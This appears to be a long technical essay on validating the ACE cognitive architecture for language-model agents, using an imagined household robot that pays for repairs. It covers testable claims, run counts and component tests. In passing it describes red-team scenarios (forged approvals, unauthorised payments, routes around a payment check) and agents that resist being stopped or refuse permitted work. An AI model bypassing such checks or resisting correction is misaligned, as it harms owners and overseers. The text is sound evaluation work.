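# Validating a cognitive architecture for autonomous agents with tests, attacks, proofs and user studies

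## The architectures to be validated and the proposed programme

A cognitive architecture is the fixed arrangement of memory, planning, control and action parts from which engineers build an agent. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and reacting to their results. The idea of a cognitive architecture came from psychology and early artificial intelligence, where researchers wanted one structure that could account for many kinds of thinking. It matters again because developers now build agents around large language models (LLMs), the learned components that read and write text, and an LLM needs many other parts around it before it can carry out a task such as hiring a plumber.

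Validating an architecture means finding out whether agents built on it serve the purpose people have for them. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an architecture called the Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) and proposes to validate it with tests of its parts, separately and together, benchmarks, simulated attacks, mathematical proofs and user studies. The plan is sensible but only a few paragraphs long, so anyone who carries it out has to supply most of the detail. No complete ACE agent existed to try it on.

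### From Soar to language-model agents

Soar and ACT-R, the best-known of the older architectures, both run on symbolic rules of the form "if these conditions hold in memory, do this". *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a toy agent that may be hungry, thirsty or both, and that eats before it drinks. In Soar, the agent's state is two yes/no attributes, hunger and thirst. Rules propose the operators "eat" and "drink" when the attributes match. Applying "eat" sets hunger to no and leaves thirst unchanged, and the agent halts when both are no. The ACT-R version keeps the same state in a "goal buffer", a small store for the agent's current task. It has three rules (eat, drink and stop) and applies the matching rule with the highest utility, a number attached to each rule. The agent eats first because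 the modeller gave "eat" a higher utility than "drink".

Both architectures have longer-term memories around this core. ACT-R separates declarative knowledge, such as the fact that an apple is a fruit, from the procedural rules that act on it. Soar has one memory for facts and another for past episodes, and it can learn.

An architecture is what stays the same when the task changes: the memories, the matching of rules and the procedure for picking a winner. The rules about eating and drinking are therefore not part of either architecture. *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) points out that an architecture "by itself does not yield behavior" until somebody adds knowledge and skills. This complicates validation, because one can only run an agent built on the architecture, not the architecture itself.

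The Common Model of Cognition, which Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom first proposed as a "Standard Model of the Mind", is an attempt to state what the older architectures share. It lists their common modules (perception, working memory, long-term memories, action) and how information passes between them. Ustun and colleagues treat a good match with this consensus as a kind of validation for an architecture. Ganeriwala and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which the Common Model's layout explained human data across several tasks far better than rival layouts did. This is respectable evidence for a theory of the human mind, but it has little bearing on whether a household robot will spend money without permission, because a faithful copy of human cognition might well do so.

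Current LLM agents look different on the surface. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write such an agent as a pair:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$$

Here M is the model or models, and H is the harness, the ordinary program code around the LLM that handles memory, tools, permissions and the order of steps. This definition divides the harness into six parts. An observation interface determines what the model sees of the world, and a context manager selects the text that goes into each call. A control loop runs the steps, and an action interface defines what the model may do. A store keeps state and files between steps. The sixth part checks results, enforces rules and handles recovery from failures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concludes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and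 model working together.

In the older vocabulary, the harness supplies most of the fixed arrangement, while the LLM does much of the work that hand-written rules did in Soar. Testers can read those rules, and researchers can translate them into a form suitable for proof, as Ganeriwala and colleagues did by hand for three small models, though they ran no automated verification. An LLM has no comparable rules to read or translate. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, describes AI components as opaque and empirical, with behaviour that comes from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules. His reference architecture, which arranges an agent's cognitive functions around a long-term memory, is one of several recent attempts to restore readable structure.

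### The six layers of ACE

ACE is another such attempt. Shapiro and colleagues borrowed the idea of stacked layers from the OSI model, the standard scheme for describing computer networks, and from the security practice of nesting one defence inside another. From top to bottom, the layers are:

1. The Aspirational Layer holds the agent's principles and mission in plain language, makes moral judgements and monitors whether the rest of the agent keeps to them.
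2. The Global Strategy Layer combines the mission with information about the surroundings and writes strategic documents for the layers below.
3. The Agent Model Layer tracks the agent's own condition, configuration, abilities, limits and memories, and fits the strategy to what the agent can actually do.
4. The Executive Function Layer turns the strategy into a project roadmap with tasks, resources, risks and criteria for success.
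5. The Cognitive Control Layer picks the next task and decides when to switch, partly by tracking the ratio of successes to failures.
6. The Task Prosecution Layer carries out one task at a time, for instance by moving a robot arm or calling another program, and reports success or failure.

Higher layers in the stack control lower ones, and lower layers pass up the information that matters to the layers above. A moral dilemma that arises during task selection should reach the Aspirational Layer, for example, but the robot's coordinates need not. Only the Task Prosecution Layer acts on the outside world. In humans, low-level reactions such as fight-or-flight can take over. Shapiro and colleagues claim that ACE's ordering of privileges prevents this and ensures that the agent always abides by its highest principles. A validation programme would have to show that this holds without exception.

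The description also leaves unclear how some of the layers connect. In one place, the Aspirational Layer has the privilege to change any other layer, but in another, its output goes exclusively to the Global Strategy Layer. Under the first reading it can stop a bad payment itself, while under the second its veto has to pass through four intermediate layers, any of which might change or drop it. The description is similarly unclear about where outside information enters. It does not enter only at the bottom, because the Global Strategy Layer may read news feeds and the Cognitive Control Layer receives live data from the environment. A tester has to settle these points before testing, since each reading gives a different system with different places to attack.

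### Jeeves and the repair

To illustrate the layers, Shapiro and colleagues imagine a household robot called Jeeves. Its Aspirational Layer contains three universal principles (reduce suffering, increase prosperity, increase understanding), the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a mission: "Obediently serve your owner and their family to the best of your ability." The mission also puts the family's interests above everything else, but it ranks below the universal principles. If an owner's order conflicts with those principles, Jeeves should politely decline and explain why.

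Jeeves mostly tidies, but repairs are a better test because they involve strangers, money and permission. If the dishwasher breaks, the Global Strategy Layer registers the fault and looks for repair options within the family's budget. The Agent Model Layer records that Jeeves can wash dishes but lacks the dexterity for electrical wiring. The Executive Function Layer therefore plans to ask permission and hire someone, the Cognitive Control Layer puts the steps in order, and the Task Prosecution Layer makes the calls, sends the emails and negotiates terms.

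In the original description, the owners approve the repair and provide the money. The task is a better test if Jeeves already has the money to pay. The task then has five steps: find a repairer, get a quote, get the owners' approval, pay, and report back.

Sifakis distinguishes between transient and invariant goals. An agent reaches a transient goal, such as a working dishwasher, and then sets it aside. An invariant goal must hold at every moment, like the rule that no money leaves the account without the owner's approval. Jeeves has to satisfy both kinds, and they can conflict. For example, a robot that never pays anyone would always obey the payment rule but would be useless for repairs.

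### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system and the specification itself serve their intended purpose. Robert Sargent's work on simulation models, which Ustun and colleagues cite, makes a similar distinction between "computerized model verification", which concerns the program's implementation of a conceptual model, and "conceptual model validation", which concerns the conceptual model itself.

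Suppose the specification is "Jeeves pays only after the owner has approved the repair", and an engineer verifies from the payment code that every payment follows a recorded approval. The owner then approves a quote of $180, the repairer sends an invoice for $240, and Jeeves pays it. The owner is rightly annoyed, but the code met the specification, which did not mention the amount. Checking the code further against the same specification would never have revealed the problem, but watching real owners approve real quotes might have.

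The gap between purpose and specification is unusually wide for ACE. Before anyone can check compliance with a principle like "Reduce suffering in the universe", somebody has to work out what it permits a domestic robot to do about an invoice. The difficulty extends beyond ACE. Sifakis complains that public and private institutions publish requirements for the cognitive properties of AI without the technical methods to implement or validate them. He also objects to judging these properties mainly by behaviour, because he thinks trustworthiness depends on how an agent uses its knowledge when it decides. The objection has some force in the repair task. A Jeeves that pays the right bill because it checked the approval deserves more confidence than one that pays every bill and happened to receive a legitimate one, even if both behave identically on that occasion.

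### What the 2023 proposal contains

Shapiro and colleagues group their methods by the three qualities they want to establish. The methods include red teaming, in which people or programs test the agent by trying to make it break its rules, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property.

| Quality | Methods | Detail in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
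| Capability | Component tests, integration tests, standard benchmarks | Correctness of each layer and of the coordination between layers; reward accumulated, task accuracy and rate of goal completion |
| Security | Red teaming, formal verification | Simulated attacks meant to cause departures from the agent's principles and policies; proofs of key safety properties |
| Alignment | User surveys and questionnaires, formal encodings of philosophical principles, "mathematical proofs of alignment" | Effectiveness, transparency, trustworthiness and alignment as users perceive them |

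They name a suite of Atari games and a simulated household, AI2-THOR, as the benchmarks. They also mention "deployment studies" in their closing summary but do not describe them.

The work will not divide as neatly as the three headings suggest. The payment rule belongs under all of them, because Jeeves cannot do repairs without handling approvals, an attacker will try to forge one, and respecting the owner's decision is a large part of alignment in a kitchen. Proofs of alignment, the most ambitious item, depend on the item beside them. A proof establishes only a formal statement, so it is only as useful as the encoding of "reduce suffering" in that statement, and the proposal gives no example of such an encoding.

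The proposal omits four other things, and any one of these gaps would stop a test team in its first week. It gives no sample sizes for runs, attackers or users, and no thresholds, so a team can't tell how many repairs Jeeves must complete or whether one unauthorised payment in a thousand is a pass. It sets no order for the methods, although it matters whether families try the robot before or after the red team does. There is also no rule for deciding which finding governs when results conflict, for example if users report that they trust Jeeves but a red team gets it to pay a forged invoice. A developer could carry out every item on the list, report only the favourable results and call the agent validated.

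The paper doesn't deserve too much blame for this, because its authors present it as preliminary theory and state that "the full ACE model has not been implemented yet" and that validation depends on a working prototype. The abstract mentions strategies "tested and observed in industry", but this seems to refer to particular capabilities, since the authors describe each layer as resting on existing research and industry work on such capabilities.

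### What has been built since

Only partial prototypes have appeared. The project's public code repository was created in September 2023, was last updated in March 2024 and has been archived, according to its catalogue record, Ecosyste.ms' *ACE (Autonomous Cognitive Entities)*. *ACE Framework*, a copy of the project's introductory page, lists a personal assistant, a game character, an "autonomous employee" and a robot as likely implementations, without presenting any as finished.

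Some people have run parts of the design. One early project, iACEui, connected the layers with message queues, so that instructions travelled down one channel and data up another. In the GitHub discussion *Using ACE Framework*, members of the team behind another demonstration, AceAF, reported that ACE consumed so many tokens (the units of text an LLM processes, and for which developers usually pay) that it had "too much overhead to be practical". They expected it to become interesting once models were faster and cheaper. Their complaint about cost leaves open whether the layers work as intended, but cost also affects validation, because every test run incurs it again. The developer jayfalls describes a separate project, *ace_prototype*, as an attempt to implement the framework. It shows 258 recorded changes and no published release.

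As of December 2026, there appears to be no published evaluation of a complete ACE agent, so the claims about what the layers guarantee are still based on the design rather than on tests of a complete agent.

### Three objects of validation

"Validating ACE" could mean validating any of three things. The first is the design idea that six layers with principles at the top make for better agents. The second is a built agent, Jeeves as a particular team has coded it, with its prompts, tools, permissions and message formats. The third is that built agent running a particular version of a particular LLM. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

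A high benchmark score may owe as much to the harness as to the LLM, which is a good reason to keep the two apart. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a software-repair system whose developers substantially raised its benchmark score by redesigning the interface between model and computer, without changing the model. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a common form of the problem, in which developers new to this work run a general benchmark, see the overall result rise or fall slightly, and cannot tell why.

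ACE makes attribution even harder because it leaves so much of the implementation open. It is presented as model agnostic, with many possible techniques suggested for each layer. Cognitive Control, for example, might run on competing neural networks, symbolic reasoning or an LLM, so two teams could follow the framework faithfully and share hardly any code.

Suppose Jeeves, running on one LLM, completes 95 of 100 test repairs (an illustrative figure). That supports a claim about Jeeves with that LLM, on similar repairs. If the team then installs a newer LLM, some of the evidence still applies. The harness check that refuses any payment without a matching approval record is ordinary code, so it will still refuse them. But the team has to test again whether the LLM can tell if "fine, whatever you think" counts as approval. The 95 repairs are also very weak evidence that the layered design helps,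 since the same LLM with the same tools and no layers might have completed 97. To credit the layers, the team would need to make that kind of comparison, probably with more than one build.

The same caution applies when moving from the design to an implementation. A proof that only the Task Prosecution Layer can reach the bank account holds for a real robot only if its engineers built it that way and nobody later added another route to the account.

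The cause of a failure is also hard to identify. One unauthorised payment refutes the claim that this Jeeves never pays without approval, but it does not show whether the fault lies in the layered design, the code or the LLM. If the engineers followed the design and the payment still went through, the failure also counts against the claim made for ACE that the arrangement of layers would itself keep the agent to its principles.

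## Writing testable claims and choosing the number of runs

Shapiro and colleagues want ACE agents to be capable, secure and aligned. Others ask for agents that are trustworthy, or corrigible, meaning that the people in charge can correct or stop them. Testers can't test for these qualities until they turn them into claims, which are statements about the agent that evidence can support or refute. Each claim needs a measure, a threshold and operating conditions, which are the users, tasks, tools and surroundings it applies to.

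### From qualities to claims

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They treat the evidence as out of date once those conditions materially change. Failure can be hard to define. If Jeeves reports that no repairer will come for the money available, the dishwasher is still broken, but Jeeves has behaved well. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it can't support a conclusion and hands the matter to a person. A test team has to decide before the first run whether to adopt that convention for repairs.

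The closest model for payments is a working draft from banking, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that a bank limit any claim that an agent is reliable to a stated level of autonomy, setting, classes of action and set of controls. It sorts actions largely by how easily someone can undo them. A person can discard a drafted email, but a payment is irreversible. Testers would also set minimum results, or "floors", before the runs, and failing a safety floor would block the agent's reliability profile however good its average performance. Under that rule, Jeeves could not offset an unauthorised payment by handling other tasks well, such as dishwasher repairs.

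*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gets from a broad word to something this specific by starting from the agent's goals and the rules it must follow. It derives requirements and metrics from them, then tests the design against concrete scenarios. For "secure", Jeeves's goal is a paid repair, and the rule is that the owner approves it first. The requirement is a check that compares the payee and the amount with the approval, and a natural metric is the number of unauthorised payments per repair task. The $240 invoice for an approved $180 quote would make a good scenario.

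Claims for the four qualities might look like this, with illustrative thresholds throughout:

| Claim | Operating conditions | Measure and threshold | Methods able to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable: Jeeves completes repairs | Common appliance faults; a set budget; owners who reply within a day | Appliance works within a week and within budget in at least 90% of tasks | Integration tests, benchmarks |
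| Secure: Jeeves never pays without approval | All repair tasks, including those with forged or misleading messages | Unauthorised payments in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks; no route around the payment check | Component and integration tests, red teaming, formal verification |
| Corrigible: Jeeves declines instructions that conflict with its principles, and stops when told | Instructions from the family, which a panel has sorted beforehand into acceptable and unacceptable | Declines at least 95% of unacceptable instructions and at most 5% of acceptable ones; obeys every order to stop | Component tests, red teaming |
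| Trustworthy: owners can tell when to check Jeeves's work | Owners with at least a month's experience of Jeeves | Owners catch at least 80% of planted errors and accept at least 90% of correct proposals | User studies |

No number of clean runs can establish "never", so the claim has two parts. The first is that every payment passes through the check in the harness, which engineers can translate into logic and try to prove. The second is how often the LLM correctly recognises an approval, which is stated as a rate.

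The third claim combines following principles with accepting correction, and the two can conflict. An agent that follows its principles will decline a harmful errand, but it may be hard to correct if it also weighs an order to stop against them. ACE ranks the owner's orders below the universal principles, so the team has to state separately that Jeeves obeys an order to stop. The team also has to count wrongful refusals, since a robot that declines everything is useless.

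To test the fourth claim, Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless but materially wrong proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the human reviewers catch. If reviewers approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate. Reflexive approval also matters for the payment claim, because a recorded approval means little if the owner approves everything.

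### Where agents break the assumptions of software testing

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes five mismatches between agents and the usual routine of software testing, in which a fixed input should produce an expected output.

The determinacy mismatch is that the same test can give different results. Jeeves may ring a different repairer each time, so testers have to decide which variations are acceptable. The decomposition mismatch is that sound parts can still fail together, for example if one layer approves "the repair" and the next treats this as approval of any price. The specification mismatch is that goals like "escalate appropriately" depend on context, and nobody can write them down completely as pairs of inputs and outputs. The environment mismatch is that repairers, prices and websites change in ways that a fixed test setup does not reproduce.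 The last mismatch is that classical testers establish correctness before release, but Jeeves accumulates memories and receives updates, so a result from March may not hold in June.

Mirto and colleagues concede that parts of this are old. Engineers of distributed systems have long dealt with unpredictable behaviour, and engineers of physical control systems with changing environments. Mirto and colleagues consider three features specific to agents, or at least worse in them: the open-ended choice of actions, the use of natural language as an interface without a formal specification, and memory that makes behaviour depend on history. ACE has all three, and its layers pass much of their information to each other in plain language. Component tests are still worth running on parts such as the payment check, where inputs and outputs are clear, but passing them doesn't establish any of the four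 claims.

The mismatches are the survey team's own synthesis, and their quantitative result is a count of papers by main concern. They searched five databases, which yielded 4,767 distinct records, added 49 candidates from other sources, and kept 262 papers from January 2019 to March 2026. Of these, 105 mainly concern behaviour, 61 safety, 47 interaction among several agents, and 35 regulation. Only 14 mainly concern whether evidence stays valid over time. A single reviewer chose which papers to include, but a second reviewer independently classified all 262 and agreed on 226.

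Mirto and colleagues warn that these paper counts do not measure the strength of the evidence, because nobody assessed the quality of the studies. Papers on validity over time made up 7 of the 53 published before 2025 and 7 of the 209 published since, so their share has shrunk mostly because of new work on LLM agents. Jeeves's testers can probably find plenty of published ways to score repairs, but far fewer ways to decide when an old score is no longer valid.

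### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose Jeeves makes an unauthorised payment in a fraction *p* of repair tasks, and the runs are independent. Each run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound *U* is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

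The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *U*) is close to −*U* when *U* is small. Solving for *n* gives the number of clean runs that a claim needs:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A claim that the failure rate is below 1% needs 300 runs without a failure, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a sample size of 2,995 for critical fields in financial documents, but warns that this is not a recommendation for every purpose.

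Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible the various failure rates were before the test.

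Claims that tolerate some failures need a longer calculation, which adds up the chances of all results at least as good as the one observed. The illustrative result of 95 completed repairs out of 100 is not quite enough to support the first claim in the Jeeves table, because the upper bound on the failure rate is 10.2% and the claim allows 10%. A result of 190 out of 200 would be enough, because the bound falls to about 8%.

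If one run produced an unauthorised payment, the team would need about 4,740 runs to put the bound below 1 in 1,000. It would have to decide before testing to allow one failure, and most owners would want the fault fixed anyway. After a fix, the earlier runs no longer count as evidence about the agent under test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the repaired version for a long time without failure.

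Testing several claims together takes more runs than testing one. If the team wants 95% confidence that four separate failure rates are all below 1 in 1,000, it can simply allow each bound a 1.25% chance of error. Each bound then needs 4,380 runs without a failure, although the same runs may serve for all four.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a new version is safer than the old one. Kaur compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean record over 520 prompts is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it does little to distinguish them. Reducing that figure to 10% would take about 4,600 clean runs.

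### Repeated runs and separate tasks

The formula assumes independent runs, and the easiest way to get more runs is to repeat the same task. Repeats have some use because an LLM's output varies. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. A single response matched the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three responses matched it 95% of the time.

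But repeated runs only give information about the task being repeated. If Jeeves arranges the same dishwasher repair 300 times, with the same simulated owner and repairer, the team learns almost nothing about how Jeeves would handle a broken boiler or an owner who replies "do whatever you think best".

Suppose the team writes 10 tasks, runs each 300 times and sees no unauthorised payment. If it treats these as 3,000 independent runs, the bound is 0.1%. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, so that all 300 repeats must agree, there are really only 10 observations and the bound is 26%. The truth usually lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for clustered data of this kind:

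$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 runs give as much evidence as about 97 independent runs, and the bound is 3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a record without failures, which is a good reason to write many tasks and repeat each a few times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles the problem by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails when the run before it failed.

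The choice of unit can change the result a lot. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false positives among 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. A finer breakdown of the same check found none among 54 units, which gave a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety verdict on the 20 components and a 20% tolerance that the researchers had fixed beforehand, and uses the finer count only as description.

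Runs may also accidentally affect one another. If Jeeves keeps its memory between tests, an approval in the third run might influence a payment in the fortieth. The team can reset the memory before each run, or deliberately test longer histories and count each history as one run. Littlewood and Strigini stress that even independent tasks have to resemble real use. If most of the test tasks involve dishwashers, the resulting bound applies only to households that mostly need help with dishwashers.

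### Failures too rare to find by testing

An owner might accept one unauthorised payment in 10,000 repairs, particularly if the bank refunds it. Aircraft controls need far lower failure rates, which testing alone cannot establish. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would have to run it for about 10 billion hours to see one failure, which would take more than a million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

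Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different argument. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some period without failure should give only even odds that it will survive another period of the same length. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving the program even odds of surviving a billion more.

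Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. The first is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In the data they examine for one program, the trend implies that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The second shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, which is valid only if they fail independently. In that case, two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times fail together once in a million. But people make similar mistakes on difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. ACE's layers may be even more likely to fail together if several of them run on the same LLM, because a forged approval that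 gets past one layer could well get past the next. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

Jeeves is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a household needs only a few repairs a year and a simulator can run each one quickly. A flight-control computer may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can measure extreme reliability in a slow system if they can run it very fast, although they exclude such systems from their discussion. Running 30,000 simulated repairs may therefore be affordable, depending on the price of tokens.

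The remaining doubt is then about the simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible and that the trustworthiness of the test equipment, including whatever decides between pass and fail, had become more important. If Jeeves's grader checks the payee but ignores the amount, even a million runs will not reveal the $60 overpayment. Littlewood and Strigini also correct the common misreading that their work set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They explain that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

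### Using prior evidence and narrower conditions

Zhao and colleagues respond to the classic argument by pointing out that assessors often know something before testing starts. They give the example of simple safety subsystems in autonomous vehicles, such as one that stops the car. These may need no machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional means. The payment check in Jeeves's harness could play a similar role.

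Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". It then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs compatible with that statement. For *n* clean runs, the resulting confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p* is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

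where θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and ε is smaller than *p*. With the 90% statement above, about 8,300 clean runs give 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000, compared with 29,956 by the earlier method. With prior confidence of only 50%, the requirement rises to about 32,700 runs, so a weak prior saves nothing. (The two kinds of confidence differ in meaning, so the comparison is a rough one.)

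Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis, and they doubt that a development method's track record can provide one. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous applications and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that rule, 90% requires eight similar payment checks that all met the target, each observed long enough to confirm it. A proof about the code would help, but it would not show whether the LLM recorded the approval correctly. Based on the evidence, I think the prior can add a lot to confidence in the payment check but much less to confidence in the LLM.

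The other way to reduce the testing needed is to claim less. The team could limit Jeeves to payments under $300 and to repairers on a list chosen by the owner, and enforce both limits in the harness. The calculation stays the same, but there are fewer ways to fail and each failure does less harm, which may justify a stronger prior or a looser threshold. Zhao and colleagues also show how assessors can take into account that a vehicle has moved to a less stressful environment.

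Operators can also gather evidence by deploying a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators limit the risk early on while safe operation builds up evidence for later stages. Updates complicate this, because test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

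### How claims go wrong

The most tempting mistake is to set the threshold after seeing the results. If Jeeves completes 84 repairs out of 100, somebody will suggest that 80% was always a reasonable target, or that the six runs with an unhelpful repairer shouldn't count. Choosing when to stop testing based on the results can be just as misleading, and is harder to notice. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without making one. A team that runs ten such batches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch, which it could then report without mentioning the others. Kaur notes that medicine responded to failures such as thalidomide by requiring trials that were large enough and registered in advance. Jeeves's team can do something similar by filing the claims, the number of runs and the rules for excluding a run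 before testing begins.

A claim with vague conditions, such as "Jeeves handles repairs reliably in normal use", allows the team to dismiss any failure as abnormal. The conditions should make clear whether they cover cases such as the owner being on holiday or the repairer asking for cash. They should also specify what Jeeves does when it is outside them. Hsu and colleagues count a claim as failed if the agent carries on after leaving the setting in which it was assessed.

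No method can test the claim that "Jeeves acts to reduce suffering in the universe", at least until somebody specifies what the principle permits. A claim that Jeeves "considers the family's interests" is just as hard to refute if the only evidence is Jeeves's own explanation. Before accepting a claim, the team can ask what result would make them withdraw it. For the payment rule, that might be a bank record without a matching approval, or a login that lets Jeeves pay without going through the check. If nobody can name such a result, the claim may still belong in Jeeves's mission, but the team can't test it.

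## Testing each layer on its own

The claim that Jeeves never pays without approval depends on a check in the harness and on the LLM's ability to recognise an approval. A simulated repair exercises both at once, so the team can't tell from a failed run which one to fix. Component tests cover them separately and use less compute, because each test runs a single layer instead of all six.

### Exact results and repeated runs

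Ordinary harness code gives the same output for the same input and starting state, so an engineer can write down the exact result in advance and run the test once. An LLM-driven layer's answers vary, so the team has to repeat each test and use a grader, which is the program, person or model that decides whether a run passed.

Most ACE layers would contain both LLM components and ordinary code. The Task Prosecution Layer, for example, might use an LLM to read an invoice and write a payment request, then use code to compare the request with the approval on record. Although the request normally comes from an LLM, an engineer can test the comparison exactly by supplying a prewritten request.

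The procedure is the same for both kinds until the last step:

1. Isolate the layer. Run it without access to the other layers, the bank or the telephone, and fix its version, prompt, settings and starting memory.
2. Replace its neighbours with stand-ins, which programmers call mocks. A stand-in sends messages that the team has scripted or recorded from earlier runs, and stores whatever the layer sends back.
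3. Vary the input. Include ordinary messages, values at the limits, malformed messages and messages that contradict each other.
4. Check the output against a contract, which is a written statement of what the layer may receive, what it must send back and what it must never do. For code, compare the output with the exact expected result. For an LLM, repeat each case a few times and have the grader apply the contract to every answer.

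*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) also scripts the LLM's answers, which makes everything around the LLM reproducible. Automatic assertions then check the recorded trace and fail the test if a stated condition doesn't hold. The paper supports the method with case studies and qualitative observations, but doesn't measure any savings in testing costs.

### The code that executes payment

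A contract for Jeeves's payment code might read: "Pay only if an unused approval names this repair, this payee and at least this amount. Pay once. Otherwise send nothing to the bank and report the reason." The team scripts the payment request, supplies an approval record and connects the code to a stand-in bank that stores every call. Some illustrative cases:

| Scripted payment request | Approval on record | Expected result |
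|---|---|---|
| $180 to the repairer | $180, same repairer | One call to the bank, for $180 |
| $240 to the repairer | $180, same repairer | No call; report the $60 difference |
| $180 to an unfamiliar account | $180, the repairer's account | No call; report the mismatch |
| The same $180 request, sent twice | $180, same repairer | One call in total |
| Amount missing, negative or written as "about 180" | $180, same repairer | No call; report an invalid request |
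| $180 for the boiler | $180 for the dishwasher | No call; ask the owner |

The assertions should check the stand-in bank's record as well as the code's reply, because faulty code could send the money and then report a refusal.

The team also has to find every other route to the bank. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. Approval controls were common, but developers did not always apply them to every route to the same capability. In 123 projects, they found a possible path by which an action that needs checking in one mode could run unchecked in another, such as an automatic mode. They present these paths as places to inspect, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. In Jeeves, the other route might be a scheduled payment or a routine that retries failed transfers, and the team should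 run the same test cases on each.

The team needs to run the LLM that reads the invoices repeatedly, but it may not need an LLM to grade the answers. If the team writes the invoices itself, it knows the correct payee and amount, and a few lines of code can compare them with the LLM's answer.

### Line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score

Engineers have three common measures of how thoroughly tests exercise code. A simplified payment check illustrates them:

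```
decision = "refuse"
if payee == approved_payee and amount <= approved_amount:
    decision = "pay"
return decision
```

Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. One test with an approved $180 invoice runs all four lines, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes in the code that the tests produce. The same test produces only one of the two outcomes of the "if", so branch coverage is 50%. A second test, with a $240 invoice, raises it to 100%.

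The mutation score measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. The score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. If the tool changes "<=" to "<", the check rejects the $180 invoice and the first test fails. If the tool deletes the comparison of payees, both tests still pass. This surviving mutant shows the need for a test in which a request has the right amount but names the wrong account.

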